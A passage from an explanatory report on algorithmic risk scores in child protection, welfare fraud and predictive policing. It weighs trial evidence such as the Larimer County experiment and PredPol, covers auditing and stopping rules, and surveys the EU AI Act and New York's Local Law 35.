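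Some critics reject the claim of progress. Pulitzer Center quotes Logan Stapleton, who co-wrote the comparison between screeners and the tool, as saying, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families." A gap can narrow because fewer Black children are removed from their homes or because more white children are, and only the first would meet Stapleton's objection. NCCPR, a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, points out that the county's removal rate in 2022 was more than 50% above the national average, even after accounting for child poverty. That is a serious criticism of the county, but it is little evidence about the score's effect, because the rate might have been just as high without the score.

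FREOPP, a think tank, links the tool to a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, but the number of cases is probably too small to support this. The tool's builders had found 21 such cases with an earlier referral in almost five years. A 23% reduction would be about five cases, and a count of 21 commonly varies by four or five by chance alone.

### The Colorado trial

The Larimer County trial deals with both problems because access to the score was randomized and the outcomes came from hospital records. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. The first time a team discussed a household, the software randomly assigned it either to a group whose scores teams could open or to one whose scores were hidden. The household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams could ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least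 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. They chose six kinds of visit in advance as signs of possible maltreatment and started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself lead to a check-up. The table shows the average number of these visits per child without the score and the estimated change with it. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

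| Hospital visits | Average without the score | Change with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures of harm fell, but none of the declines is significant at the usual 5% level. The estimated 21% fall in injuries is compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. When the researchers combined the six measures into one index, harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score, with a p-value of 0.046. Children whom the county removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The score's effect is about a ninth of that difference,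 which is large for an intervention that only displays a number on a screen.

The index result only just meets the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had chosen the index's six components in advance, but not how to combine them. Most other methods of combining them gave similar results. A simple count of separate visits gave a 13% fall with a p-value of 0.10.

Most of the benefit seems to come from a few children. With the score, the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, or about 20 children. The researchers had not planned this test, but the result is hard to dismiss as chance. From it they estimated savings of $1.25 million, at $62,500 in public costs for each child spared maltreatment. Even a quarter of that would slightly exceed the $280,000 that the tool cost over two years, but the estimate is only as reliable as the figure of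 20 children.

#### Were the teams choosing better?

The county investigated about the same share of families in both groups, so the gain can't come from extra visits. As the previous section described, teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Across all risk levels, children whom teams screened out later suffered less harm when the score had been available. Among children whom teams screened in, investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries in about 11% of cases when teams had the score and 6% when they did not. This evidence is useful because it comes from people who saw the child, not from hospital codes.

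Nearly all of the score's reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, where the team's notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. This fits the earlier explanation that a ready summary of a family's history lets the team focus more on the new allegation.

The researchers found no significant fall in hospital visits overall, or in the low-priority visits they used as a check. This is evidence against another explanation, that families in the group with the score had become less willing to go to hospital. When a fault kept teams from opening a score they should have had, children did about as well as those in the group without scores.

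#### The findings on disparities

The evidence that disparities fell is much weaker than early reports suggested. The estimated gaps in harm between poorer and better-off children, girls and boys, and Hispanic and other children shrank by half or more, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills reported a highly significant result in earlier drafts, then traced it to an error in how their statistical software ran the test. Allegheny County's 2023 summary still lists a 56% reduction in hospitalisation disparities in Colorado as significant.

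Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with below-median risk. With it, the rates were about the same. This comparison is imprecise because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23. Across all risk levels, the score reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is also imprecise. Half of referrals in Allegheny involve a Black child, so it is a far better place to study the question.

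#### What removals would have shown

The trial found no detectable effect on removals or re-referrals. It was so small that it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. Re-referrals fell by 5%, which could easily be chance. New reports from the police, who tend to be right, fell by 12.5%, while reports from teachers and other school staff rose by 7.6%, though these changes are uncertain.

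An evaluator with only the agency's own records would have concluded that the score had no effect. Nearly all the evidence on the effects of Allegheny's tool comes from such records.

The trial has its own limits. Larimer is richer and much whiter than most large US counties, and five people discuss each referral there. The study is also part of a research programme led by the tool's builders. The county did not impose a default at any score, so the results can't be used to defend Allegheny's default investigations.

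### Douglas and Northampton

The earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado, assigned scores by team and day, so a family reported twice could have a score the second time and not the first. This made cases with and without scores harder to compare and, together with disruption from the pandemic, left the trial too small to measure effects on children. In the trial, the score shortened the discussion of each referral by about 5%.

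Baron and colleagues found that supervisors in the Northampton County trial who saw the score arranged more removals and services for the highest-risk children. They also found that subsequent maltreatment referrals fell, with no sign of wider racial disparities. The children may have been safer, but the extra removals could also account for some of the fall, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report. Hospital records would help to distinguish between these explanations.

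### Trials in policing

Police departments also help produce the outcomes evaluators use to judge them. Arrests depend on what officers do, and extra patrols can deter some offences while increasing the number of others that are recorded. Victims' reports are a better measure, though they have the gaps described earlier.

The Los Angeles trial of the aftershock model behind PredPol assigned days at random. On some days officers received the model's map, and on others they received one from a police analyst. Mohler and colleagues estimated that at the average amount of patrol time, patrols based on the model reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols based on the analysts' maps had no significant effect. (A parallel study in Kent compared the accuracy of the forecasts.)

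The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the marked boxes. Officers have more spare time on quiet days, so less crime can lead to more patrolling, just as more patrolling can lead to less crime. The same bias should have affected the days when officers used the analysts' map, which is some reassurance. Still, a significant effect for one map and an insignificant one for the other do not prove that the model's map was better at preventing crime. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol.

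*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests in the same experiment. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the model's maps and days when they used the analysts'. There were more arrests in the model's boxes, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there. This is decent evidence that replacing the analyst with software did not make arrests more unequal. It can't show that either map led to fair arrests, because both drew on the same police records.

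*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, RAND, 2014) describes a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which three police districts used forecasts of property crime for seven months and three carried on as usual. Property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with forecasts. However, with six districts, only a large effect would have been detectable, and commanders did not carry out the planned response consistently. The trial therefore can't show whether the forecasts were useless or the police barely used them.

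*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) compared crime and arrests in places that a predictive algorithm did and did not target. Serious property crime fell where the algorithm directed police. But racial disparities in enforcement widened, including in arrests from traffic incidents, where officers have a lot of discretion.

This finding is compatible with the Los Angeles result on arrests because the two studies measure different effects. In Los Angeles, officers went to hot spots on every day of the experiment, and only the source of the map changed. Jabri's estimate includes the effect of sending police to a place at all. Patrols directed by software could easily deter burglary and increase traffic arrests of Black drivers, even if patrols directed by an analyst would increase those arrests at least as much. A city that wants less crime without more unequal enforcement has to measure both,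 since PredPol's target, recorded crime in a box, covers only crime.

### Can an imperfect target improve decisions?

In the Larimer trial, children seem to have come to less harm even though the model predicted removals, which are a flawed target. This suggests that such a score can still help if it contains some information about danger that staff would otherwise miss. Suppose a team can investigate 30 of 100 families, and 10 of the 100 children are in danger. Working from the allegations alone, the team might find 5 of the 10. Investigating the 30 families with the highest scores might also find 5. If the two methods miss different children, a team that uses both to choose its 30 families could find 7.

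This result depends on people who know something the model doesn't and are free to act on it, so it doesn't justify a system in which the score decides. It also lends little support to the systems in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, since neither city showed that its investigations left anyone better off. The trials don't show that removals were the right target either, because none of them compared a score trained on removals with one trained on another outcome, such as injuries treated in hospital. A better target might have prevented more harm at the same cost.

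In child services, the best-supported finding is that scores change which families agencies investigate. In Allegheny, the tool probably also narrowed the racial gap in investigations, at least for high-risk referrals. The evidence that harm to children fell comes from the study with the strongest design, but it covers one county and the result is near the edge of statistical significance. A second trial with hospital data would therefore be more useful than another study of removals. The claims about racial gaps in removals and in harm are promising but unproven. In policing, the evidence that forecasts themselves reduce crime is weak, and the fact that they may make enforcement less equal is reason enough not to assume that a correct prediction has done any good.

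## Auditing a system in use and deciding whether to stop it

Few agencies will run a randomised trial, so most checks on a risk score happen while staff are already using it. City auditors in Rotterdam and inspectors general in Chicago and Los Angeles carried out such checks. Auditors' findings depend on what the agency lets them see, but more technical access doesn't always help them judge whether the score has the right target.

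### What an auditor can find at each level of access

Each row of the table assumes that the auditor also has everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What it can reveal | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | A stated target that differs from the goal, or no plan for what staff do about a high score | Whether the software matches the documents |
| Outputs | Which groups or places the system flags most | Why it flags them |
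| The model file | How each input changes a score, including inputs that stand in for excluded ones | Whether the training cases resembled the population |
| Training data without labels | Groups with too few cases, or with an unusual mix of cases | Whether people with high scores had more recorded violations |
| Labels | Error rates by group among people already investigated | What an investigation of everyone else would have found |
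| Outcomes from a random sample | The real rate of the recorded outcome, and the cases the system misses | Whether the recorded outcome is the harm the agency cares about |

To check for objective misspecification, an auditor should first ask for the definition of the label, the instructions staff follow when they record it, and a count of how cases entered the training data. The model file is useful for different questions. Anyone who read that Allegheny County predicts removals, or that Amsterdam predicted "investigation-worthy" applications, could ask whether those outcomes matched the goal.

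Agencies often withhold even these basics. Feathers reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, requested information about Fraudcaster, a benefit fraud score that a private company sells to cities and states. Some agencies released contracts that required the company to deliver validation tests, but refused to release the results. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam needed nearly two years to get the training data, model file and code, which they called the "holy trinity of algorithmic accountability", and they never got the labels.

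The check in the last row of the table also has a limit. Rotterdam's random sample could show how many recipients had broken a rule, but honest mistakes would still count as violations. To correct for this, someone has to read the case files or find a record of harm that the agency did not create.

### Who reviews the target, and when

One named official should own the choice of target. The best candidate is whoever answers for the goal, such as the head of child services. A data team can judge how well a model predicts its target but has no special authority over what the agency wants, and a vendor has a product to sell. Someone outside that official's department should review the choice every year against the written specification. Some events should prompt an earlier review:

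- The law or the way staff record outcomes changes. Pennsylvania widened its definitions of maltreatment at the end of 2014, so older labels no longer meant quite the same thing.
- Staff keep overriding the same kind of high score, as when Allegheny's screeners lost faith in high re-referral scores.
- An outside measure of harm, such as hospital injuries, stops rising with the score, or rises with it much less for one group.
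- Staff find a new use for the score. Chicago's police began writing scores into arrest reports.

The agency also needs a stopping rule that a system could realistically pass or fail. Amsterdam demanded certainty that its model would not discriminate, which no model could realistically provide. A welfare office might decide in advance to stop after 12 months unless investigations prompted by the score find costly overpayments at least a quarter more often than random investigations do. The rule could also limit how unevenly fruitless investigations fall on different groups. If permission to use the score expires on a fixed date, those who want to keep it have to make the case for it. Otherwise, a system may run until its funding ends, as Chicago's list did.

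### What random investigations cost the people chosen

That stopping rule works only if the office keeps investigating some people at random. Without a random sample, a city can't tell a fall in violations from a change in whom it checks. The table assumes that 21% of recipients have broken a rule, as in Rotterdam's sample. The margins are for 95% confidence, and the last column compares two groups that each make up half of the sample.

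| People chosen at random | Checked with nothing wrong | Margin on the overall rate | Margin on the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | ±8.0 points | ±16.0 points |
| 300 | 237 | ±4.6 points | ±9.2 points |
| 1,000 | 790 | ±2.5 points | ±5.0 points |

A sample of 300 would easily distinguish random selection from a model that finds violations in 31.5% of cases, the rate implied by Rotterdam's "50 percent" claim. To reliably detect a gap of five percentage points between men and women, the city would have to combine several years of samples.

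Checks burden the 237 people with nothing wrong, but most of that burden would exist without the random sample. Rotterdam was already re-examining at least 1,000 people a year and could have set aside 300 of those places for random selection. Those 300 checks would find about 63 violations, compared with about 95 if the model chose the people. Random selection would therefore find roughly 32 fewer violations and put roughly 32 more people through a check for nothing. That seems justified if a check means sending in bank statements, but it is much harder to defend if investigators search the home. A city can reduce the burden by starting with the lightest check that would settle the question, leaving out people it has examined recently, and telling those selected that they were picked by chance.

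A child-protection investigation can badly frighten a family, so a county should sample only families someone has already reported. It should review the files first, then visit a small share of the families it would otherwise have screened out. Police can't stop people at random to measure crime, so they need surveys of victims instead.

### Contesting a score

People can contest a score only if they know that it exists, what it predicts and which records it used. In 2013 Michigan launched MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud. Feathers reports that it had a 93% error rate and automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of people who qualified for them. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. A decade later Tony Paris, a lawyer for claimants, still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. In 2021 more than 30 state legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent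 expert audit the code, but the bill never left committee.

Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M, argues that governments should disclose an algorithm's inputs and their weights whenever it helps to deprive people of liberty or property. Disclosure would let someone correct a wrong record, such as a debt that belongs to a person with the same name. It would do less for a mother in Allegheny County whose record accurately shows that she once spent a night in jail. Families with that history may well have more child removals, but the mother objects that removals are a poor guide to danger, and an official who handles individual appeals can't resolve that objection.

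An agency therefore needs one procedure for correcting records and another for handling objections to the target. Staff should be able to correct a record and recalculate the score before anyone acts on it. Objections to the target should go to the official responsible for it and into the yearly review, along with a count of how often residents had to correct each type of record.

### Illinois stops Rapid Safety Feedback

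Illinois used a target much closer to the goal than Allegheny's. Jackson and Marx (2017), in *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, report that the state's Department of Children and Family Services paid $366,000 for Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from the non-profit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology. The program scored children from 1 to 100 after an abuse allegation. The department said the score rated their risk of being killed or severely injured within two years.

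In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Gizmodo reports that the program had given 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious injury and 369 a probability of 100%. It had not flagged Itachi Boyle or Semaj Crosby, two children under the age of two who died after several allegations.

These scores can't have been probabilities, because then about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury. Eckerd Connects replied that a score measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of severe harm, and said it had corrected the confusing wording on the department's screens. Such a score may still rank children usefully, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a probability.

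The missed deaths are weaker evidence against the program than they seem. Eckerd Connects said the 4,100 flagged cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it analysed. Suppose 100 children across all these cases came to severe harm, and the program had flagged 30 of them. It would have done ten times better than chance but still missed 70 children, and each could have become a news story about its failure. Walker said the program was not predicting "any of the bad cases". If that was true of every severe case, it was a good reason to stop using the program. To show that it was true, the department needed to count all severe cases and report the share that the program had flagged. Eckerd's reply didn't give these figures either.

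The department acknowledged multiple errors in the data it had supplied, and Eckerd Connects believed that better data would have changed the results. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department now wanted to change how it indexed and linked its investigations, and was considering legislation to let it keep records of unproven allegations. Linking a child's records properly would help staff whether or not they used a model. Keeping records of unproven allegations is more doubtful, because it would also give wrongly reported families a permanent record.

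Illinois chose the kind of target that Allegheny's builders rejected as too rare. That rarity makes a model hard to check as well as to train.

### Oregon replaces its screening tool

Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool went into use in 2018. Its builders started from the first version of Allegheny's tool. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, wrote in 2019 that it wanted the tool because investigations had grown from about 29,000 in 2012, when staff assigned 43% of 67,466 reports for investigation, to about 44,000 in 2018, when they assigned 51% of 85,974. It also noted that a child was removed within two years after 13% of the investigated reports, but also after 8% of those that staff had screened out.

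The tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4, one for the risk of removal if staff investigated the report and one for the risk of a new investigation if they did not. The department trained the first model only on investigated reports and the second only on the rest, and presented this as a remedy for selective labels. It was at most a partial remedy, because the tool applied both models to every new report, including kinds that staff had nearly always handled in only one of the two ways.

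Oregon went further than Allegheny on race. The department argued that leaving race out of a model achieves little, because inputs such as the number of past reports can stand in for it. It set different thresholds for different racial and ethnic groups so that the rates of false alarms and of misses would each be about the same across groups. But this correction, like Amsterdam's reweighting, relied on past official decisions being correct.

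In May 2022 the department told its staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) quotes the email as citing "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities in who is investigated. A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, said the tool would not work with the state's new screening process, but declined to describe the disparities or explain the decision further. Weeks before the announcement, an Associated Press investigation of Allegheny's tool had prompted Senator Ron Wyden to question the department about racial bias.

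The replacement was Structured Decision Making, the set of checklists that did worse than a model in the California comparison described earlier. The checklists might still be fairer, or the tool they replaced might have made disparities worse, but the department gave outsiders no way to tell. An agency that stops using a score should publish the result that persuaded it and explain how it will judge the replacement by the same measure. Other agencies considering a similar tool could then learn from the decision.

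### Federal scrutiny of Allegheny's tool

In January 2023 the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* revealed that federal civil rights lawyers were looking into whether the county's tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Several people had filed complaints the previous autumn. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, filed one for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to regain his daughter from foster care. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes another family at the centre of the inquiry, Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who lost custody of their seven-month-old daughter after seeking medical advice about her feeding problems.

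The tool had sometimes used diagnoses of mental, behavioural and developmental disorders, and data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that many disabled people receive. The county replied that such data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support. The first argument is circular if the outcome is a removal, because caseworkers and judges may remove children from disabled parents more readily than from other parents in similar circumstances. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota expert on child welfare and disability, has found that the child welfare system affects disabled parents disproportionately. The second argument is a reason to offer help, which the county could do without opening an investigation.

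The Justice Department declined to comment in 2023, and no outcome had become public by December 2026. Allegheny County still says the tool is in use and does not mention the inquiry on its public page.

### What the law required by December 2026

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it make the agency disclose the target? | Does it reach language-model tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on some individual crime prediction | In force since February 2025 | No | Yes, if the tool makes the banned kind of prediction |
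| EU duties for high-risk benefits and policing systems | Start on December 2, 2027 | Yes, but mainly to regulators | Yes, if the use is on the high-risk list |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Open to the public | Loosely | Yes |
| New York City's Local Law 35 | Yearly reports | Not necessarily | Yes, if the tool supports decisions that affect the public |

#### The EU's bans

The EU's AI Act bans only some predictive policing. It prohibits assessments of a person's risk of offending that are based solely on profiling or personality, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields notes that forecasts for places fall outside the ban unless police use the location data to profile a person. Software like PredPol would therefore remain legal. A list of individuals like Chicago's comes closer to the ban, but the Act exempts systems that support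 a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement of any of them. Some US cities have gone further than the EU, including Santa Cruz, California, which banned predictive policing in 2020.

The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, which could affect welfare and child protection. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from unrelated facts, such as a spouse's nationality or a person's performance at work. Singling people out for extra inspections is enough to count as unfavourable treatment. Another example is an agency that profiles families and removes children over minor lapses such as missed doctors' appointments. The guidelines allow fraud scores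 based on relevant, lawfully collected data. These tests cover a score's inputs and consequences, so a model trained on labels that mix mistakes with fraud could still pass them.

#### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The Act's duties for high-risk systems address the choice of target more directly. Developers have to document what a system is designed to optimise for and what they assume the training data measure. Honest documentation would expose many of the gaps described in earlier sections. But it is meant for regulators, and the public gets only a shorter entry in a database. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain the documentation through the regulators. That gives them the first level of access in the table of audit levels, but not necessarily labels or outcomes. The regulation also lets agencies that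 use AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias.

The same regulation postponed the duties for systems on the high-risk list, including those for law enforcement, until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A city that launches a welfare score in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost four years before these duties apply.

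A system can still be classified as high-risk when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover decisions about both employment and public benefits. Under the employment chapter, a system counts as making decisions if the person who formally decides relies on it significantly. The exceptions for minor tasks don't apply to systems that profile people. If the Commission reads the benefits rules the same way, Amsterdam's assurance that staff made every final decision would not have exempted Smart Check.

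#### The Dutch register and New York's yearly reports

Entries in the Dutch register, which began as a voluntary scheme, can reveal little. In its entry for Smart Check, the Municipality of Amsterdam lists the aim, the kinds of data and the label "research-worthy", but not how staff decided which past applications deserved that label. It gives no error rates and does not explain why the project ended. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot, yet it still states that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do, although the pilot's results supported neither claim.

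New York City's Local Law 35, passed in 2022, requires every agency to list each year the machine-learning and predictive tools that make, or help staff make, decisions affecting the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts 86 tools at 19 agencies in the report for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Residents and journalists can use the list to find tools to ask about. But an agency can list a tool and describe its purpose, such as helping staff prioritise cases, without naming the outcome the tool predicts.

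#### Language-model tools

All of these rules are broad enough to cover language models, but they fit them less well. The draft EU guidelines treat software that scores job applicants' written answers as high-risk, but treat filing their CVs as a minor task. A tool that summarises a family's history for a hotline screener falls between the two. The city also did not train this tool to predict a single recorded outcome, so a question about its target on a form would get no useful answer. On a better form, the agency would state what instructions it gave the model and whose judgment it used to test the summaries.

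Police departments are adopting AI tools faster than anyone is writing rules for them. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes software that turns body-camera footage into draft police reports. If the drafts change which incidents officers record, or how they classify them, they will also change the data used to train the next crime-forecasting model, though a department may not think of the drafting software as predictive.
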